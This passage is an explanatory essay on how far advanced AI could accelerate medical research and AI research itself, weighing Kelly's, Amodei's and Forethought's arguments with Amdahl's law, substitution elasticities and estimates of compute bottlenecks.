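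A short trial could also detect an effect on survival if the treatment were strong enough. Among adults, the risk of death doubles about every eight years. A treatment that gave 70-year-olds the bodies of 50-year-olds would reverse two and a half doublings and divide their risk by about 5.7. Suppose a trial split 3,000 people with a normal death rate of 2 percent a year into two equal groups. In the first year, about 30 people would die in the placebo group and about 5 in the treated group. Chance would almost never produce such a difference, so one year would be enough to show that the treatment saves lives.

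No known treatment comes close to this. Some damage may also be beyond repair, since a new nerve cell would not contain the memories of the one it replaced. But the example weakens Kelly's fifth premise, that the necessary chain of experiments would take longer than his readers have left to live. Trials take a long time when treatments are weak or slow to act, and nobody has shown that every treatment for aging must be weak or slow.

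Even after a spectacular first year, doctors would not know for decades how long the repair lasted, or whether people who began treatment at 40 did better than those who waited until 70. They would have to wait fifty years to learn whether treated 70-year-olds can live to 120.

Some side effects take decades to appear. From the 1940s, American doctors gave many pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol (DES) to try to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, researchers in Boston linked DES to a rare vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it while pregnant with them. A larger trial in 1950 could not have revealed this sooner, because the daughters had to grow up first. A superintelligence might have predicted the danger from the chemistry, but it would have had to be very sure of its prediction to replace twenty years of observation.

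Patients can benefit from a treatment long before anyone has answered such questions. A sick man of 90 may reasonably accept an unknown risk of cancer in twenty years, while a healthy woman of 30 probably should not. Old people would also have the strongest reason to join the first trials. At present, a man of 97, Kurzweil's age in 2045, has nearly a one-in-three chance of dying within a year. If an AI designed a working repair on his 97th birthday, he would have about a one-in-two chance of living to join a trial two years later, but only about a one-in-a-hundred chance of surviving a ten-year wait for approval.

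## How much more intelligence would speed up science

A man of 97 might live to receive such a treatment if AI could save enough years of research. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress across biology into 5 to 10 years.

Amodei, who has worked in biology and neuroscience, rejected two extreme views. The first is that a superior intelligence would solve almost every problem within seconds or days. He answered that people need time to build hardware and run biological experiments, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The second is that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because real-world data and social obstacles already limit the pace of progress. He found this equally implausible, though he noted that careful thinkers such as the economist Tyler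 Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias had raised it as a serious concern. Kelly attacked the first view but also expected a super AI to accelerate science, so he and Amodei disagree mainly about how much.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei borrowed his method from economics. An air force with ten planes and eight pilots can fly two more missions if it hires two more pilots, but a third adds nothing because every plane already has a pilot. Similarly, the marginal returns to intelligence are how much faster or better a task goes when only intelligence is added. They may be high for one task and almost zero for another.

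He had in mind an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It can work on its own for weeks and direct people and laboratory robots through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million copies at the lowest speed would do the work of ten million people, slightly more than the roughly nine million researchers UNESCO counted worldwide in 2018.

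He listed five factors that would limit these copies, and three of them overlap with Kelly's argument:

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Kelly's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and many experiments must follow one another | Premise 4 (experiments run at nature's pace) and premise 5 (the chain of steps is too long) |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little collider data to choose between them | Premise 2 (existing data are too few) |
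| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict very far ahead how three bodies will move under one another's gravity | Part of premise 3 (simulations cannot replace experiments) |
| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits | None |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors | None |

Amodei also used Kelly's example of a particle collider. He doubted that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better than today's physicists with the same data, except perhaps by building a bigger collider sooner.

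Intrinsic complexity is a different obstacle from the one Kelly described. Kelly said that people would have to check simulations against reality, but in a chaotic system even a correct simulation soon fails, because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 1. Then

days of useful forecast = log₂(1 / starting error)

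A starting error of one-thousandth allows about ten days of useful prediction, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten more. Much of biology is more predictable than this. For example, insulin reliably lowers blood sugar. The limit therefore affects some medical questions far more than others.

Amodei was more pessimistic than Kelly about human constraints, since Kelly said nothing about regulators or funding in 2008. The organisers of the metformin trial have waited eleven years for money, and faster thinking would not obviously have helped them.

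Amodei expected most of these limits to loosen with time. An AI might learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, or help create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He thought intelligence would be "heavily bottlenecked" by other factors at first, but would increasingly be used to get around them. This answers premise 4 well if the premise means that the length of an experiment never changes. But researchers would have to check a new dish method against results from animals before relying on it, so the first improvements would come at the old pace.

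### The case for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei estimated that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress. His examples include genome sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thought that smarter researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and he gave four reasons:

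1. Very few people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill and not luck.
2. Many of them could have come years earlier.
3. The successful projects were often small ones that looked unpromising, so money was not the main limit.
4. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

The first and third reasons are weaker than they look. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets a better laboratory and better students, which would help her make another even if she were no smarter than her colleagues. Small projects that failed are mostly forgotten, so nobody can tell from the successful ones how often ingenuity was enough.

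CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a late discovery. He wrote that scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. But Japanese researchers had found only a strange repeated pattern in bacterial DNA in 1987, and nobody knew what it was for. In 2003 the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica searched databases and noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched DNA from viruses, which suggested a defence against infection. Several journals rejected his paper before one published it in 2005. This part of the story supports Amodei, since Mojica's idea came largely from existing data and his colleagues were slow to accept it.

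The rest of the story is closer to Kelly's account. Scientists at the food company Danisco confirmed the defence in 2007 by exposing yogurt bacteria to viruses. Other groups needed several years of further experiments to find the parts of the system. In 2012, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that they could direct one of its proteins to cut DNA at a place they chose. A cleverer reader might have saved some of the 25 years, but probably not most of them.

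The calculation also depends on whether progress that doesn't come from new tools speeds up. If tools account for half of progress and only that half advances ten times as fast, biology advances 10 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, and a century of progress takes about 18 years. Amodei expected the other half to speed up too, because he thought it mostly follows from the tools and because the AI he described would do nearly everything biologists do.

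He was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both are speed-ups of at least a hundredfold. His reason was that some experiments can run side by side but others have to follow one another, which causes an unavoidable delay. However, a thousand years of progress would fit into ten only if it required no more than ten year-long experiments in sequence. Later discoveries build on earlier ones, so the required sequence presumably gets longer as progress continues, and nobody knows how long it is for even the next century.

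### What would still have to wait

By Amdahl's law, a project can go ten times faster only if the waiting that remains is at most a tenth of the original time. Real projects differ greatly in this respect:

| Project | Original time | Waiting that would remain | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's search for a cheaper protein recipe | 6 months | 5 days of incubation | 36 |
| An average drug, if developed as fast as Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine | 16 years | 11 months | 17 |
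| From the CRISPR tool to the first approved treatment based on it | 11 years | 1 year of watching patients | 11 |
| A lifespan study in mice | 3 years | 2 to 3 years | 1.5 |

The CRISPR treatment is Casgevy, which British regulators approved for sickle-cell disease in November 2023. In the main trial, doctors counted how many patients went at least twelve months without a severe attack of pain. A speed-up of eleven would leave time for only those twelve months, with none for animal tests or the treatment itself, so the limit is below ten unless doctors accept a shorter observation period.

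A field can still advance ten times faster, even if no single project does, if ten times as many projects run at once. Amodei's forecast is therefore more plausible for the number of new treatments than for the time any one of them takes.

### Amodei on trials and lifespan

Amodei argued that clinical trials are slow partly because of bureaucracy but largely because most drugs barely work. He noted that the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months, so doctors need huge studies to measure the benefit. Smaller effects do require larger trials to detect. He thought a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish, which would allow several attempts in a decade. He thus accepted premise 4 but rejected premise 5.

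He also wrote that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months and arguably should have done so in about two. Moderna's vaccine did take nine months from the first injection to authorisation. To authorise it in two months, the FDA would have had to skip most of the wait for safety data after the second dose, and doctors might have had to infect volunteers deliberately to get results in time.

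Amodei predicted that the compressed century would bring the prevention or cure of nearly all natural infectious disease and the elimination of most cancer. He noted that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, and thought reductions of 95 percent or more were possible. At 2 percent a year, a century of progress would reduce the rate by 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 percent, and a 95 percent reduction would take 148 years. Reaching 95 percent would therefore require a somewhat greater speed-up than he predicted. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which faster laboratory research would not have sped up.

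His boldest prediction was a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150. He argued that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. He acknowledged that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing the deaths of children, but this weakens the comparison more than he allowed. If a quarter of children die at birth and everyone else dies at 80, life expectancy is 60. Saving all the children raises it to 80, but still nobody lives past 80.

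He had better evidence from animals. Some turtles live for 200 years, and he wrote that drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. The Interventions Testing Program initially reported gains of only 9 to 14 percent for rapamycin in mice, and even a 50 percent gain is only half the increase needed to double lifespan.

Amodei thought researchers most needed a reliable marker of human aging, one that a drug could improve only by slowing aging. Today's aging clocks do not meet that standard. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he conceded that scientists might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it.

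### Critics who expect more from intelligence

Many readers on the forum LessWrong found this forecast far too cautious. They objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly above the best human scientists for the whole 5 to 10 years. They argued that if his AI can do research, it can help design better AI, and its successors might be as far beyond Nobel laureates as laureates are beyond schoolchildren. Amodei addressed this in another footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he says he expects AI to help create more powerful AI but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit the pace.

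That answer assumes much of what the critics dispute. The returns to intelligence diminish if the other factors stay fixed, but Amodei himself expected intelligence to provide ways around many of them. Some readers suggested robots or molecular machines that would speed up experiments tenfold or more. Such machines could remove most of the preparation and queuing from a project like GPT-5's. They would speed up a mouse study much less, unless they also let researchers avoid using mice.

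One reader went further and argued that the laws of physics fit on a postcard, so experiments in biology only reduce the amount of calculation needed. Others replied that the laws do not describe the starting state, so a mind that knew all of physics would still have to find out what a dog is. The calculation would also be too large for any known method.

Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, answers a more general version of this point. Many problems become drastically harder as they grow, so some critics conclude that extra computing power will give an AI little advantage. Gwern replies that the AI may also have other resources, and that small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionately large effects. The imagined device that needs twelve new proteins would be an example. Raising each protein's chance of success from 46 to 94 percent only doubles it, but makes it more than 5,000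 times as likely that all twelve work. Amodei doubted that a century of progress could fit into one year because too many things would have to go right the first time, but getting things right the first time is where a much more intelligent designer would help most.

The April 2026 LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* explains Amodei's caution as its title suggests. His definition of powerful AI does require less than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because a mind can be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner without being far smarter. Amodei also preferred a moderate pace, writing that the changes he described were probably close to the limit of what society could absorb without extreme turbulence. That is a reason to want progress to be no more than ten times faster, but it is not evidence that progress would stay within that limit.

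### Chollet and Yudkowsky on friction in science

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and later the ARC puzzles, argued against the idea of rapid self-improvement in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He thought that science already works like a self-improving AI, since each discovery gives scientists better tools for the next one, and yet it advances at a roughly constant pace. He judged that physicists made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He attributed this to growing friction, as scientists have to study longer before they can contribute, their fields get narrower, and larger groups are harder to coordinate. He also argued that when one part of the system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

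In a reply published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had been advancing at a constant pace, but he blamed human bureaucracies and human brains. Every child has to learn everything from the beginning, while a machine can copy what another machine knows. He cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who planned their moves together online, which suggests that people combine their intelligence very inefficiently.

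This works well against friction from schooling and committees, but less well where the problems themselves have become harder. Physicists in the 1930s could discover particles with equipment that fitted on a table, but finding the Higgs boson required a collider in a 27-kilometre tunnel. An AI that required no schooling would still have needed the collider, or some other source of the same data.

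Yudkowsky also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks, because people find ways around them. He repeated an objection that also applies to Kelly, that a learner may need some experience of the world, but not much. His new example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which, after three days of playing against itself, surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Go is an unusually favourable case, however. The program had the exact rules, so it could play millions of games inside a computer and every result was correct, but nobody has such rules for the human body.

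In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky wrote that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but their computers stayed the same, he would not be surprised if progress went only 50 times faster. Amdahl's law gives that result if researchers spend about 2 percent of their time on waiting that faster thinking cannot shorten. This rough estimate does not contradict Kelly's view of medicine, because Yudkowsky deliberately excluded new experiments in physics and biology, where waiting would take up a larger share of the time.

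In January 2025, Chollet co-founded Ndea, a company that aims to build AI to speed up scientific discovery. This is consistent with his essay, in which he denied that there would be an intelligence explosion but expected AI to keep contributing to progress.

### Critics who expect slower change

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and expected AI to take decades to transform society. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI will face similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in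 its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

The case supports Kelly's claim that ideas must be tested in the real world. Slow adoption is a weaker objection to Amodei's medical forecast, because he was writing mainly about invention. He also argued that medical inventions have an unusually good record of being used, since patients generally get drugs once regulators approve them, even though the drugs take too long to develop.

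Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes a blog about drug research for the journal Science, argued in 2021 that the drug industry's main problem is that most drugs fail in human trials, and that software for finding molecules faster does little about it. The average timetable supports him, since eliminating the four and a half years of discovery would shorten a 16-year path to eleven and a half years, a speed-up of only 1.4 times. Amodei's AI would have to do more than find molecules, and he expected it to develop cell and animal tests that predict much better what happens in people. If it could, Lowe's objection would lose most of its force. But somebody would have to compare the predictions with the results of human trials to know whether the tests worked.

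Other critics question the idea that intelligence can simply be added to a task. Programmable Mutter's *The engineer as magus* likens Amodei's picture to "genius-as-a-service", which customers could turn on like a tap, and compares him with Renaissance magicians, who confused artifice with intelligence. Amodei's list of limiting factors answers part of this criticism, since it describes where more intelligence would achieve little.

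### Estimates in 2025 and 2026

Amodei has become more definite about when powerful AI will arrive, but his view of what follows has stayed much the same. In 2024 he wrote that it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) repeated that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. Soon afterwards, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave a 90 percent chance that it would arrive within ten years, and said he had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take one to three.

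In the same interview Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI "the starting gun" for curing diseases. Researchers would still have to make the discoveries, and companies would have to manufacture the drugs and get them approved. He said again that trials would go much faster than people are used to, but not infinitely fast. He told Patel he now worried about approvals, because he expected a backlog when AI produced more drugs than the process could handle.

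His worry seems justified. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024. To approve ten times as many, about 7,500 drugs would have to enter human trials each year if only 6.7 percent continued to pass every stage. If AI made drugs four times as likely to succeed, fewer than 1,900 would be enough. Choosing better drugs would therefore relieve regulators and trial clinics far more than finding candidates faster.

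Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main thesis but accepted a limit to it. In November 2025 they published points of agreement with the forecasters behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI research accelerates rapidly. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong artificial general intelligence, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if people built and deployed it in the near future. This narrows their dispute with Amodei, whose 5 to 10 years begin only when a system of roughly that kind exists.

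## Experiments in AI research itself

Such a system might arrive sooner if AI took over improving AI. An intelligence explosion also seems to escape Kelly's objection, because its experiments run on computers and don't depend on slow biological processes such as aging in mice. Kelly made no exception for it, and in 2017 he applied the same argument to the invention of new minds. Since then, the main dispute has been whether a shortage of computer chips would limit progress even if AI generated plenty of ideas.

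### Experiment compute

Suppose a researcher thinks of a new way to adjust a neural network during training. She usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether it will help, so she trains two small models, one with the new method and one without, and compares their errors. If the new method does better, she repeats the test on larger models, because some methods work well only at certain sizes. Her company will then risk using it in the long, expensive final training run that produces a model for release.

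Experiment compute is the computing power used to test new ideas. Epoch AI, a group that researches AI trends, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and artificial training data, among other things. The split is approximate because Epoch AI combined reports of OpenAI's total computing costs with its own estimates for the final runs. Smaller companies can copy some of what their rivals have learned, but according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

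These experiments take calendar time too. If a large training run takes three months, a company can complete only four in sequence each year, however fast its researchers think. But a better algorithm can reach the same result with less computing, so the next run can be shorter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that experiments and training runs could keep getting faster in this way. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) If each improvement halved the length of the next run, the total would be

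3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 months

Better algorithms can shorten an AI training run, but nothing comparable can shorten a mouse study. So far, however, developers have mostly used better algorithms to train more capable models rather than to finish training sooner.

### The substitution formula

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another. Applied to AI research, it is

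output = (a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r)

Output is the pace at which AI methods improve, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour by people or machines. The weight on compute is a, and r sets how easily labour can replace compute. Economists usually express this ease as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). At an elasticity of zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra compute, like the surplus pilot in Amodei's example.

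Let a be 0.5, and let K and L both start at 1, so that output is 1. A company then adds AI researchers but no chips. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as L grows, and output approaches 0.5^(1/r). An elasticity of 0.5 means that r is −1, so unlimited labour can at most double the pace. An elasticity of 0.8 means that r is −0.25, and the ceiling is 16 times the original pace. At an elasticity of 1 or more there is no ceiling.

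| Research labour | Pace at elasticity 0.5 | Pace at elasticity 0.8 | Pace at elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the last two columns barely differ, so a company that had just increased its research labour tenfold would find it hard to tell whether it was heading for a ceiling.

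The ceilings also rise as companies buy chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If one company's experiment compute grew at that rate, a ceiling of 16 would become about 53 after a year. Factories must make the chips and builders must put up the data centres, so this growth takes calendar time. Supporters of the idea of an intelligence explosion usually ask what software could do without this growth in hardware.

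### Estimates of the bottleneck

Epoch AI argued that compute and labour are probably complements, meaning the elasticity is below 1. It knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it used 0.7, an estimate from American manufacturing. With that value, the formula gives a ceiling of about 5. Epoch AI concluded that a software-driven explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes this argument and gives several reasons to doubt it. Economists often estimate such elasticities from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. Their estimates also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer. The median guess of eight AI researchers was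 that progress would be about six times faster if everyone in their field were as good as its best people. This suggests that talent matters a great deal, though it is based on only a handful of opinions.

Forethought thought a ceiling below 10 was implausible. It expected unlimited researchers to design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software, all to a greater extent than a washing-machine factory could. It concluded that r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher.

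These figures assume that a is 0.5. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill's central guess is that compute accounts for about two-thirds of an AI company's research spending. If a is two-thirds, the ceiling at r = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8, which is lower than Forethought considered plausible. Forethought could answer that r must then be closer to zero, but that answer would rest on its judgement of the ceiling, not on a measurement of r.

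Forethought called the paper a rough research note and gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that software could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. (Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.) A 100,000-fold increase would take more than four years at recent rates of growth. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a different measure and starts from the point where AI has fully automated the research. It gives about a 60 percent chance of more than three years' progress in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten.

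Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A company should buy much more compute per employee if compute can easily replace labour, but the ratio should hardly change if it can't.

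Whitfill and Wu first estimated an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. At that value, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of computing. But test runs on larger models need more compute. A company with ten times as many chips that trains models ten times as large can run no more full-size experiments than before. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

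The same data thus support both sides, and Whitfill and Wu did not claim to know which version is right. They also had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant. If the companies ran more or fewer of them over time, that version's estimate could be badly wrong.

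### Diminishing returns

Removing the ceiling would not be enough to cause an explosion, because good ideas also get harder to find. Ho and Whitfill measure this with the returns to research. If doubling the research inputs doubles the efficiency of AI software, the returns are 1. When returns are above 1, progress accelerates because each improvement adds more than enough research capacity to produce the next. Below 1, progress slows unless someone keeps adding people or chips.

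For OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With a two-thirds weight on compute, the inputs together grew about 3.16-fold. Software efficiency roughly tripled, so

returns = ln 3.0 / ln 3.16 ≈ 0.95

That is close to the threshold. But during a software explosion only labour grows, and labour has a weight of one-third, so the returns fall to about 0.32. Doubling the number of AI researchers would improve efficiency by only about 25 percent. The feedback loop dies out even though this calculation uses an elasticity of 1, at which the pace of research has no ceiling.

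Forethought has a good reply. Doubling the efficiency of AI software also lets researchers run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips, so both inputs grow and most of the slowdown from fixed compute disappears. The reply works only if researchers can learn what they need from the experiments that now need less compute. If they have to test ideas at nearly the size of the largest models, more efficient software may lead to more capable models whose tests need as much compute as before.

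### Whether small experiments predict large ones

If an experiment at a thousandth of full size gave reliable answers, a company could run a thousand tests for the price of one. Forethought argues that researchers must already be doing something like this. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run substantially fewer experiments near full size. Forethought writes that algorithmic progress should have slowed if researchers had depended on those experiments.

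The history shows that many useful ideas need no full-size test, but not that small tests are enough by themselves, because developers were still training much larger models every year and could learn from each one. Whitfill and Wu add that a fixed advantage from small experiments would not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To keep the loop going, the AI researchers would have to get steadily better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

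Evidence from Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT makes this harder. In 2025 they estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing needed to train language models about 1.5-fold a year at small scale, but 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. Many of the gains were therefore bigger in big models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

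Here A is the quality of the algorithm and T is training compute. Suppose a researcher improves A from 10 to 100 and tests the new algorithm at T = 10. Capability is 100 both before and after, so she concludes that the idea has failed. At T = 100, the same change raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. A superintelligence might predict this from theory, but only if it had a better theory of training than anyone has now. If T stayed at 100, raising A above 100 would not increase capability any further.

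Real algorithms are less extreme, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Companies were planning larger models, so their researchers looked for methods that work at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods suited to the chips they had. We can't tell from past data how many such methods exist, because nobody at the leading companies has had to search under those conditions.

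Forethought has since conceded, in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. This would halve the returns to research and "could very plausibly block" a software explosion.

Ho and Whitfill proposed settling the question by experiment. A company or funder could randomly assign different computing budgets to teams of researchers and compare how much each team improves the software. Researchers could also test systematically whether methods that work in small models still work in large ones. The most informative version would need a training run as large as those of the leading companies, which few organisations can afford.

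### Feedback loops in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish measures of how much their models contribute to research. Cunningham and colleagues collect several, all of them self-reported:

| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of how much Claude multiplies their productivity, in a 2026 survey | About 4 times |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Up about 8 times |
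| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 64% in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run AI for in-house coding, over six months to July 2026 | Up 100-fold |

The figures suggest that AI now does a substantial part of the work, but they don't show that algorithms are improving faster. An engineer who writes eight times as much code may still have to wait for chips to test it on. People also tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers and found estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's fourfold figure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that standard tests of AI models may also fail to reflect how far companies have automated research in practice.

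To find out whether the loop can sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues follow it through three steps:

1. More research effort improves the algorithms. They set the returns at 1, because both inputs and efficiency had been growing about threefold a year.
2. Better algorithms produce more capable AI. Tripling their efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.
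3. More capable AI adds to research effort. If those 7 points triple it, progress keeps its pace without new chips or people, and if they do more than that, progress accelerates.

The threshold is about 15 percent more research effort for each point on the index. The best evidence on the third step is Anthropic's survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose by about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research output probably rose by less than the productivity of individual engineers.

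The 9 percent is also an average. If productivity was flat for the first 8 points and quadrupled over the next 8, the recent rate would be about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The threshold depends on the speed of algorithmic progress. Published estimates for language models range from 2.5-fold a year for basic training at the largest scale to tenfold for all kinds of software improvement combined. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold would be 18 percent under the lower estimate and 7 percent under the higher one. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that an explosion has not begun.

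*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a similar impasse with a different argument. In its model, an intelligence explosion requires AI both to do more of the tasks in AI research and to do them with less computing. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people hold up progress, and if it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within their margins of error, an explosion followed in 49 percent of the simulations. It never happened in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and it happened in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

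Tadepalli's model includes the compute needed to run the AI researchers but deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so his figure does not answer Kelly's objection. He uses the model to examine whether machines could replace human thinking in AI research. A shortage of chips for experiments could still prevent an explosion that the model allows.

AI may also speed up only part of the research. Suppose half the computing in a training run goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Even eliminating the first half would only double the run's efficiency, as Amdahl's law predicts. Cunningham and colleagues expect such unevenness to cause temporary growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the unimproved part becomes the bottleneck.

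### The dispute over training data

Even with enough chips, AI companies might run short of data. Forethought uses three categories suggested by the AI researcher Herbie Bradley. A company may need more data of a kind it already has, better examples of skills its models already practise, or examples of skills its data lacks altogether. Bradley and Dwarkesh Patel have argued that AI will have to work in the world to learn much of what people do. On this view, a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers would not quickly produce a machine good at everything, because most jobs take practice to master and the companies lack records of that practice.

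Forethought replies that the AI researchers would first invent a better way of learning. A network trained to play chess cannot play Go, but the same method can train another network to play Go, as DeepMind showed with AlphaZero. A method developed on computer tasks might likewise learn other jobs from as few examples as a person needs. But today's models still need far more training examples than people do, and Forethought admits that it is unclear how much this has improved. It thinks several approaches look promising, but nobody has yet shown that any of them works.

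A related objection is that AI cannot go far beyond human knowledge by studying what people have written, and has to try new things and find out whether they work. Forethought agrees that progress will get harder once AI reaches the limits of what people know. Companies can now pay experts to demonstrate their skills, but no expert can demonstrate a skill that people don't have. Models also understand today's AI methods partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use them. When an AI invents a new method, that material doesn't exist yet, so the next model may understand the new method less well than older ones.

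Forethought expects these problems to delay an explosion but not stop it, because they should slow every stage by about the same proportion. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes less time than the last. But if the slowdown grew, and the three improvements took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate.

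AI research has an unusually good source of feedback, since a test run shows within hours, days or months whether a new method has reduced a model's errors. Proof-checkers provide similar feedback in mathematics, as do the rules in Go. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could improve rapidly at designing algorithms, and at other work that computers can check, while making much slower progress elsewhere. An intelligence explosion of this kind would disprove Kelly's claim about inventing minds, but the new AI would still have no results from patients.

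Forethought thinks companies could quickly gather the missing data on most jobs. If a thousand people in one occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI could learn from more than 300 years of experience. This would work well for accounting, where a few months include most of what an accountant does, but not for testing an anti-aging drug, whose long-term effects take decades to appear.
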